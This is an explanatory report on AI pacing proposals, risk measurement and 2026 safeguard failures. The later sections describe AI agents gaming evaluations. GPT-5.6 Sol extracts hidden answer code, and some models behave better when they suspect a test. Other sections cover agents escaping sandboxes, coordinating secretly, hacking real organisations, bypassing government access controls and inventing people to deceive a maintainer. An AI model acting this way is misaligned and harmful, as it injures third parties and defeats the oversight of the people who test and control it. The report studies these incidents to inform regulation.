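Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, examine the letter's request in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They suggest that a government first specify when automated research becomes likely to pose severe risks. If a company passed that threshold, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the most dangerous research to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. The researchers aren't certain that pacing research would do more good than harm, so for now they recommend preparations that would cost little if the danger never appeared.

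### Why Amodei changed his mind

In September 2026 Amodei went further than the letter and called on companies to slow down now. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, but he changed his mind for two reasons. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, he said, mainly because companies were using AI to build its successors. The Hugging Face break-in also convinced him that a swarm of agents with similar goals and greater abilities could cause a catastrophe. He did not see the break-in as one company's failure, because milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

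METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which supports the first reason, although the estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. The second reason is harder to assess. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that OpenAI had deliberately switched off production safeguards for the test, and that Amodei doesn't explain how he got from this incident to a takeover of the internet within six to twelve months. The break-in shows that agents can coordinate attacks nobody requested, but it is weak evidence of how soon they could do so on a much larger scale.

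Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, independent assessors with access close to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
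3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify that the other complied.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. For the third step, Amodei described four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

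Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In his November essay, he gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. The first reason would lose most of its force if China joined the pause, but the other two would remain. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. The answer would show whether Amodei rejects a pause because of the race with China or because he expects careful development to succeed.

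### Five principles for a law

The November essay turns the general call into an outline for American legislation for companies at or near the frontier. Developers would have to assess a new model's risks before training it or using it internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly, but could limit sensitive details to regulators or independent evaluators.

Government agencies, or organisations they license, would run the mandatory tests that Amodei had already proposed in June. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), the tests would include attempts to steal the model's weights and the company's research secrets. If officials found an unacceptable risk, they could block training and internal use as well as release.

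Companies would have to host embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, some of whom work permanently inside the banks they oversee. Evaluators on the premises can notice a skipped test or strange behaviour in a training run, which a visiting auditor could miss because they see what the company has prepared.

The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The fifth, which Amodei calls pacing the frontier, would have a qualified agency set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each. The agency would block the training or deployment of any model that crossed a threshold without those safeguards. Unlike the commerce secretary under the FRONTIER Act, the agency would not have to find an imminent danger, so the developer would bear the burden of proof.

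Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can mostly exceed, and he would keep existing liability for developers that comply with it. Anthropic had circulated a different approach in Congress, in a draft bill that Politico reported on in October, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The bill would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The commerce department could have halted a model only by asking a federal judge, and only over an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

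Two days after that report, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the language on state law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz judged the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and doubted that it was clearly better than passing nothing. Legislators would be wise to ask which of the two documents the company will lobby for.

### How much a waiting period would slow development

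Companies already use AI to write code, filter data and make chips run more efficiently. Amodei would allow this, but he wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. Because there are many stages in between, he would draw the line with the 60-to-90-day wait before a new model may help improve later ones. The wait would apply only to significantly more capable frontier models, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. Work on alignment, security and safety would probably be exempt.

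Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It applies to each model that advances the frontier, and safety work with the new model can start immediately.

How much the wait slows a company depends on how much it can do without the new model. Suppose a developer needs 180 days to get from one finished frontier model to the next, using the newer model throughout. If all work on capabilities stopped during the wait, the cycle would grow by the full waiting period. In practice, researchers would carry on with the older model. If they worked half as fast with it, they would do 30 days' worth of work during a 60-day wait, and the cycle would grow by 30 days, to 210.

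| Waiting period | Cycle if capability work stops | Cycle if work continues at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 days | 180 days |
| 14 days | 194 days (8% longer) | 187 days (4% longer) |
| 60 days | 240 days (33% longer) | 210 days (17% longer) |
| 90 days | 270 days (50% longer) | 225 days (25% longer) |

More generally, if the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one does, a wait of *W* days delays the successor by *W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days, provided the developer doesn't finish the successor during the wait. If *s* is 1.3, a 90-day wait delays the successor by only about 21 days. METR's estimate of a doubling covers more than one generation of models, so the gain from a single new model may well be smaller than the table assumes.

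The same rule would restrain a faster cycle much more. Suppose automation cut the cycle from 180 days to 30. Researchers working at half speed with the older model would need 60 days to build the successor, so a 60-day wait would double the cycle. A 14-day wait would lengthen it only to 37 days. Amodei compares the speed limit to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away, but the comparison fits the 60-day wait better than Anthropic's own 14-day wait.

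The boundaries of any such rule are hard to define. A team that uses the new model to find faults in training exercises may make the next model both safer and more capable, and the company has a reason to call this safety work. A company might also improve its models in small steps, so that no model is "significantly" more capable than the last. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge what counts as safety work. Tech Trenches complains that nobody has committed to checking Anthropic's 14-day period or publishing a record of which jobs used the new model.

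### What Anthropic delayed and what continued

Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if its safeguards were not ready. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

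The company is using the time mainly to protect its weights from theft and to improve alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, many from teams that make models more capable, and is now moving more than 100 others. It has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Before adopting a major new training method, staff now assess whether it would make models harder to monitor.

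Anthropic continued to release models, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. By the end of November, it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. A company that delays pretraining can also still improve its existing models through post-training, so capabilities may advance during the six weeks.

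Outsiders can't check the original schedule, but they have some independent reason to believe that Anthropic moved it. In the prospectus for its share offering, filed on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining for more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Still, only Anthropic decides when its safeguards are good enough for training to begin, and Amodei wants a government agency to be able to overrule that decision.

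### OpenAI's proposal

On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI published a statement by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, with two principles for industry-wide standards. OpenAI wants limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

OpenAI's limits would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. OpenAI goes further here than Amodei, who would let a model of any capability proceed if its safeguards were good enough. The limits restrict development, but they could rise as safety methods improved and "as human capabilities grow".

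The wording leaves open whether people who use AI tools count as more capable. If they do, each new model could raise the limit for the next, whereas a limit based on unaided people would move slowly.

At the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on monitorability, meaning how reliably people or other systems can tell what a model is doing and why. It says models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. A developer that reached the threshold would have to show that its monitoring still worked before it built anything stronger. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

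OpenAI says society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but it does not specify a limit, a date by which the standards should apply or a body to enforce them. It says it wants rivals to follow the same standards because in September it paused training of its most capable models, at what it calls "a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other companies were being as careful.

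### Too small, or too easy to evade

Häggström calculated that Anthropic's promise would delay development by at most 84 days, and by less if work continued with older models. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports Amodei's reply that the company may lengthen its wait over time, and that even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor. A trial can show whether researchers can separate safety work from capability work, which a legislature would need to know, but it can't provide much of the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

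Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts that risk reports and audits will have much force. He can't see how to write a reporting requirement that would keep a determined company from complying on paper while ignoring its purpose. Anthropic already maintains one framework to comply with California's law and a more demanding one as its own policy. The large companies already test their models before release, so a law that only required testing would change little. The important question is who decides when a test result is bad enough to stop a model.

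Amodei's proposal partly answers this objection by giving an agency the power to block training and internal use. That power's effectiveness would still depend on well-chosen thresholds and on officials willing to use it against some of the country's most valuable companies. Embedded evaluators could help by telling those officials when a report leaves out something important.

Early experience with such evaluators is mixed. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, and measured an acceleration that outsiders could not have measured. But Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so others cannot fully check the conclusion. Mowshowitz adds that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because employee-like access exposes intellectual property and is expensive to arrange. A law could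 specify what evaluators may see and require them to protect it, as bank supervisors must protect confidential information.

### Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

A company is free to delay its own models, but it takes a legal risk if it agrees with its competitors that they will all delay. American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers lose if rivals agree to release better products more slowly. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the leading carmakers for allegedly conspiring to hold back pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt.

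Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. An association of engineers once banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978, holding that competitors can't decide for themselves that competition is too dangerous. AI companies could argue that their case is different, for instance because a shared safety standard isn't a ban on price competition. But an unlawful agreement can lead to criminal charges and triple damages in private lawsuits, so their lawyers have good reason to be cautious.

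According to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026), Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competing frontier companies discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Such a waiver could be limited to waiting periods, safety thresholds and the sharing of incident reports, leaving prices, customers and product plans under the ordinary rules. Officials could attend the talks and keep a record. But even discussing when to train the next model reveals a company's product plans.

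Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. According to Mondaq, he warned that people could see this as "moat digging", an attempt to keep smaller companies out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes its own structure for safety talks.

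If Congress set a waiting period, companies would need no waiver, because each would be obeying a law rather than keeping an agreement with its rivals. Companies may also lobby together for such a law. The waiver matters mainly if legislation takes years or never passes, since the companies would then need another way to slow down at the same time.

### Whether the rules would protect incumbents

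Rules imposed by law can still favour the companies that ask for them. Il Foglio calls Amodei's plan a case of "raising rivals' costs", because a burden that Anthropic has accepted becomes an advantage once the state imposes it on competitors less able to bear it. The newspaper cites the economist Bruce Yandle, who observed that Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons while bootleggers supported them for profit, and it says Amodei plays both roles.

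Some of the proposed costs are large. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That is $200 million a year, or 40% of the annual revenue of a developer with $500 million in revenue, California's threshold. A law need not require evaluation this expensive.

Amodei answers that the regulation he supports applies entirely or mostly to frontier companies. A critic quoted by Hot Air replies that Anthropic's sample legislation defined frontier models as those trained with 10^25 operations, about a hundredth of what the leading models now use. If that was the only condition, the law would have covered many developers well behind the leaders.

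The plan's testing and evaluation could entrench incumbents, but its waiting period is less likely to protect the leader. In Anthropic's version, the wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a company that is catching up could start using its newest model immediately.

The companies have financial reasons both for and against slowing development. Anthropic raised a record $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, and investors expect it to grow. It warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue. But a reputation for caution may attract customers and staff, and rules that bind all developers would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful. OpenAI has the same reason to want shared standards. Anthropic's shares rose by about 10% on the day of the second essay, but funds that track a major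 index had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

Critics attribute opposite motives to Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and objects to letting the industry police itself. A social media post that Hot Air reproduces claims instead that Anthropic had missed its schedule and wanted its competitors to wait. Outsiders can't rule out either motive.

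The whole plan relies on the evaluators, so their independence is a more practical concern. The American Conservative reports that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister. Hot Air claims that Anthropic in effect controls the outside auditors, but the ties it describes don't establish that.

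Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, and they add to the conflict of interest when a company picks and pays its own assessor, as it would under the FRONTIER Act. In the banking model that Amodei cites, the federal agency that supervises national banks employs its own examiners and charges the banks for the cost, so a bank can't replace an examiner who finds too many problems. Amodei would allow either government evaluators or private ones with a government licence. Private organisations could start sooner, since they already have people who understand frontier models, but a law that used them would have to stop each company from picking its own assessor.

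## Whether the risk can be measured well enough to set conditions

Amodei and OpenAI would both let developers pass a capability threshold once they show that their safeguards are good enough. This rule requires measuring how capable or dangerous a model is, ideally before the developer trains or deploys it. Regulators and companies have four main measures: training compute, capability tests, trials of how much the model helps people, and perplexity, which OpenAI favours.

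### Training compute

A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, from the number of chips and how long they will run, so it is convenient for laws such as the EU AI Act, which presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations. But compute is only an input, and developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less of it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many different tests on a single scale, estimates that these savings have come somewhat faster than earlier research suggested.

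Suppose the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by two thirds each year. A model that took 10^25 operations in 2023 would then take about 3.7 × 10^23 in 2026, one twenty-seventh of a threshold set at 10^25. If the legislature never lowered the threshold, it would gradually stop covering models with the capabilities that had prompted the law.

Training compute also does not measure the capability a finished model gains from reasoning for longer before it answers. A model may fail to solve a problem with a minute of reasoning but solve it with an hour, though its training compute is the same.

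Toh and Jain (2026) conclude in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that compute should set "a floor, not a ceiling". Models above the threshold would get close scrutiny, but falling below it would not be enough for a model to count as harmless. Compute is therefore a reasonable way to decide which developers must test their models. It is a weaker basis for a cap, because no later test would correct the cap's errors.

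### Tests of capability

Testing a model directly avoids the need for a proxy, but most benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) saturate within years or even months, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Once every leading model scores near the top of a benchmark, its scores can't be used to tell which model is more capable, so a legal threshold tied to one benchmark would soon need replacing.

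METR's time horizon is meant to be a more durable measure. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then calculates the length of task that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating.

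| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these figures robust. If a law required stronger safeguards at a horizon of 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the threshold under the usual rule and above it under either alternative. None of these rules is obviously correct, because a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it has shown some skill at finding weaknesses in a computer system, which is one of the abilities regulators worry about.

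METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgement may well be sound, but METR relied on the developer's evidence where its own measurement had failed. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

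Models also increasingly recognise tests, which makes the risk harder to measure. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a study of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. They trained both to avoid covert rule-breaking, such as hiding information from a user. In tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But after the training, the models wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and they broke rules less when they believed this. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

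METR likewise saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. A good result on a test of conduct is therefore harder to interpret than a bad one. Tests of ability have the same weakness if a model can fail on purpose.

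Testers can also underestimate a model because they haven't found the best way to use it, and their results apply only to the model with the tools it had during the test. According to the Centre for Future Generations, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both found that adding tools and supporting software to a model can bring out dangerous abilities, including deception and hacking.

### Trials with human participants

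Researchers can test whether a model would help someone build a weapon by giving the model to some people, withholding it from others and comparing their results. The difference that access makes is called the model's uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies the term to beneficial abilities as well as dangerous ones.

The largest public trial of this kind in a working biology laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without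 guidance in four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease.

The main measure was whether a participant could grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce the virus. Four people with AI did all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

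The interval is wide because few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The partial results looked better for AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that the benefit of AI was about 1.4-fold for a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 that includes the possibility of no benefit.

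These results contrast with those of computer-based tests. METR (2026) notes in a post about the trial that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. In the laboratory trial, models often gave novices incorrect DNA sequences, and the novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

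A regulator who relied on the computer tests alone would probably have overestimated how much these models helped beginners in a laboratory. Before seeing the results, a panel of specialists and skilled forecasters also overestimated this effect, predicting success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it.

The trial is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Two new models came out while it was still running, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, about six months after the last session. They warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate, since both models and users may improve. The trial also tested only novices, and trained biologists are better at spotting a model's errors and asking it the right questions.

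Most other trials are much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares such studies, including laboratory trials with eight and ten participants. Trials this small are useful for planning larger ones, but they can't support a decision to release a model.

### Perplexity

Because benchmarks wear out, Pachocki proposes a different yardstick in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Testers give the model text that it did not see in training and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, over *N* tokens:

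log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

Suppose a passage has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 0.92, and their average, the log-perplexity, is about 0.80. Perplexity is *e* raised to that power, or about 2.2, so the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.2 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

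The scores of OpenAI's models have fallen from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to 0.91 with GPT-4 and below 0.8 with its latest models. Pachocki reports that a model at about 0.76 began to solve important open problems in mathematics. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. A limit of 0.70 would therefore require a developer to stop before an unknown change, without identifying any particular danger.

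Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it improves when developers find better pretraining methods, as well as when they buy more chips. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that a METR employee who writes as Tenobrus prefers it for that reason. Developers can also estimate the score in advance, as OpenAI did when it predicted GPT-4's score from much smaller training runs. A regulator could therefore, in principle, apply a limit before a large run began.

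However, scores from different companies are hard to compare. Another company's model might predict the same passage equally well, but its software might divide the text into five tokens instead of four.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 4 | 5 |
| Probability of the whole passage | 4% | 4% |
| Log-perplexity | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Bits per byte, if the passage is 20 bytes long | 0.23 | 0.23 |

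Company B appears to have the better model only because it divides the same total by a larger number. A single company may also change its method from one model to the next. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that GPT-3 used about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000. Measuring bits per byte solves this problem because it divides by the length of the text itself. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested it as a future standard. Meanwhile, Microsoft reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. Readers can compare this with OpenAI's figures because Microsoft used OpenAI's test text and divided it the same way.

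Scores also depend on the choice of text. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that OpenAI measured its models on a snapshot of its own code. A model trained on more code could score better on that snapshot without being better at biology. If OpenAI published the snapshot for everyone to use, developers could train on it and improve their scores without improving their models. An independent body could avoid this by keeping a secret test set, provided that companies gave it access to their models before post-training.

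Perplexity also doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and is far more capable. Nearly all of the progress came from post-training and longer reasoning. Pachocki acknowledges this gap, and OpenAI would combine perplexity with other evaluations. He also concedes that nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is inherently unpredictable. Near that minimum, a small improvement in score could reflect a large gain in ability, so regulators wouldn't know how far apart to set their thresholds.

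### What a negative result proves

When a test finds no danger, the model may be harmless, or the test may have missed the danger. The more likely the test was to find a danger that existed, the more reassuring the result is.

The biology trial illustrates this. Suppose someone thought beforehand that AI was equally likely to double a novice's odds of success or to make no difference. If AI doubles the odds, a trial with a 36% chance of detecting this would miss it 64% of the time. If AI makes no difference, the trial would correctly find no effect about 95% of the time. After a negative result, this person's probability that AI doubles the odds should fall only from 50% to about 40% (0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95)). With a 90% chance of detection, the same result would lower it to about 10%.

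Very small trials provide even less reassurance. If ten novices try to produce a virus and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because ten people who each had a 26% chance of success would all fail about 5% of the time. Researchers would need about 3,000 participants, all of them failing, to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, draws too strong a conclusion from one trial. Reflection tested whether its Beam model gave novices more help than another model, Kimi K3, in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The report says that the sample was small, that one participant was an outlier, and that the findings were not statistically significant, yet it concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". Failing to find a difference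 between two models doesn't establish that both are harmless, because both might help a great deal.

Some developers act when they cannot rule out a danger, as OpenAI did in August 2026 with GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities. This is a much lower bar than proof that the danger exists. For example, a rule might apply to any model that at least doubles a novice's chance of success. The trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62 neither establishes a doubling nor rules it out. A developer would therefore have to add safeguards if the rule required action whenever the danger could not be ruled out, but not if the regulator first had to prove it. If the threshold were instead a fivefold increase, the trial would be enough to rule out the danger, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025.

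The choice also affects how well companies test. A developer that must act only on proof of danger benefits from weak tests, because they rarely prove anything. If it must act unless it can rule out the danger, it has a reason to pay for better tests. But no experiment can rule out every risk, so a "cannot rule out" rule has to specify how large a danger the developer must rule out and with what confidence.

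### Stopping without a measure, or drawing a line without one

People who favour restricting development see these measurement problems as a reason to stop. If tests can't reliably detect danger, a developer may satisfy every condition and still build a catastrophic model, an argument that is strongest where the harm would be irreversible. The Centre for Future Generations therefore wants governments to define which systems are too risky to develop and to require safety guarantees before development begins.

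Opponents of a ban reply that it also requires measuring risk. If compute, test scores and perplexity are all poor measures of danger, a threshold of 10^25 operations or a log-perplexity of 0.70 would be arbitrary. And if uncertainty alone justified a ban, legislators could use the same reasoning to ban many other new technologies.

Both arguments have some force, but neither supports as much as its advocates claim. A rough measure can justify a precaution such as a speed limit, which applies to careful and reckless drivers alike. But a rough measure is a poor basis for a permanent ban or a long prison sentence, so the uncertainty favours limits that a regulator can revise as the evidence improves.

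The uncertainty is also easier to reduce for some dangers than for others. Researchers can learn more about biological uplift by running larger trials with newer models, but recruiting more participants would not show whether a model behaves well only because it recognises the test. Poor measurement is therefore a stronger argument for restriction when the concern is loss of control than when it is misuse.

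Supporters of restriction would have reason to reconsider if testers showed they could find deliberately hidden dangers. Researchers could train some models to conceal an ability or a harmful goal, mix them with ordinary models, and ask independent testers to identify them. If the testers found nearly all of them over several generations of models, a test that found no danger would be much stronger evidence of safety. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably remain unconvinced, because they doubt that lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones.

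The most relevant evidence for opponents of restriction would be a large uplift in a laboratory trial with current models. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a future study found fivefold uplift. Kapoor and Narayanan would also want to know whether AI was helping defenders as much as attackers. Smaller effects would be harder to detect. At the success rates in the 2025 trial, a study would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

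## Whether safeguards keep working as models grow more capable

Evidence about safeguards comes from incidents as well as planned tests. Several times in 2026, AI agents got past protections that their developers or testers had relied on, and the investigations that followed give some idea of how such protections fail. In the four best-documented cases, a company or a government institute was testing a model with some of its usual safeguards switched off. These cases are therefore weak evidence about the products that customers use, but stronger evidence about what can go wrong inside the organisations that build and test frontier models.

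### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. To see the models' full ability, it disabled the filters that normally block hacking and relied on isolation instead. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment with no direct connection to the internet, and got any software it needed from an internal service.

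OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 traces the escape to that service. All the agents shared it, so they could use it to leave one another messages. It also had previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 units of Hugging Face's live servers, copied four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

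Hugging Face noticed the attack first, largely with its own AI tools, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Reports ‘Unprecedented’ Autonomous Hack by AI Agents*. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI connected its agents to it.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff traced it to the hacking test but advised there was no need to stop. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared service. The responders rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. Incident-response leaders had not yet understood that the agents were coordinating.

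*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. OpenAI says the agents were looking for answers to the test, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt think they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

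This outside review had limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact any non-public information, and their review did not cover the earlier incidents in training. They had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable".

### Three other cases from 2026

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs the company reviewed, models broke into the systems of a total of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open, and nobody was watching the tests closely enough to notice.

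In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so it was available. The earliest incident happened in April, and Anthropic found all three in late July. The two organisations it had contacted by then hadn't noticed anything.

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent doing ordinary research on medical spending broke through the access controls of a government portal for Medicare statistics. The AI Incident Database records that the agent bypassed repeated blocks, read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. The agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

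Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review and had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the responsible agency at an address for security tips from the public, and staff first saw the email the following afternoon. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agrees that the breach might otherwise have remained undiscovered. By early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents.

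The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident in late July. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access, expecting them to download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters. In ten runs, the agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

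AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, three days after the conduct began, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The sandbox remained intact, and no agent tried to break out of it or attack AISI's other systems.

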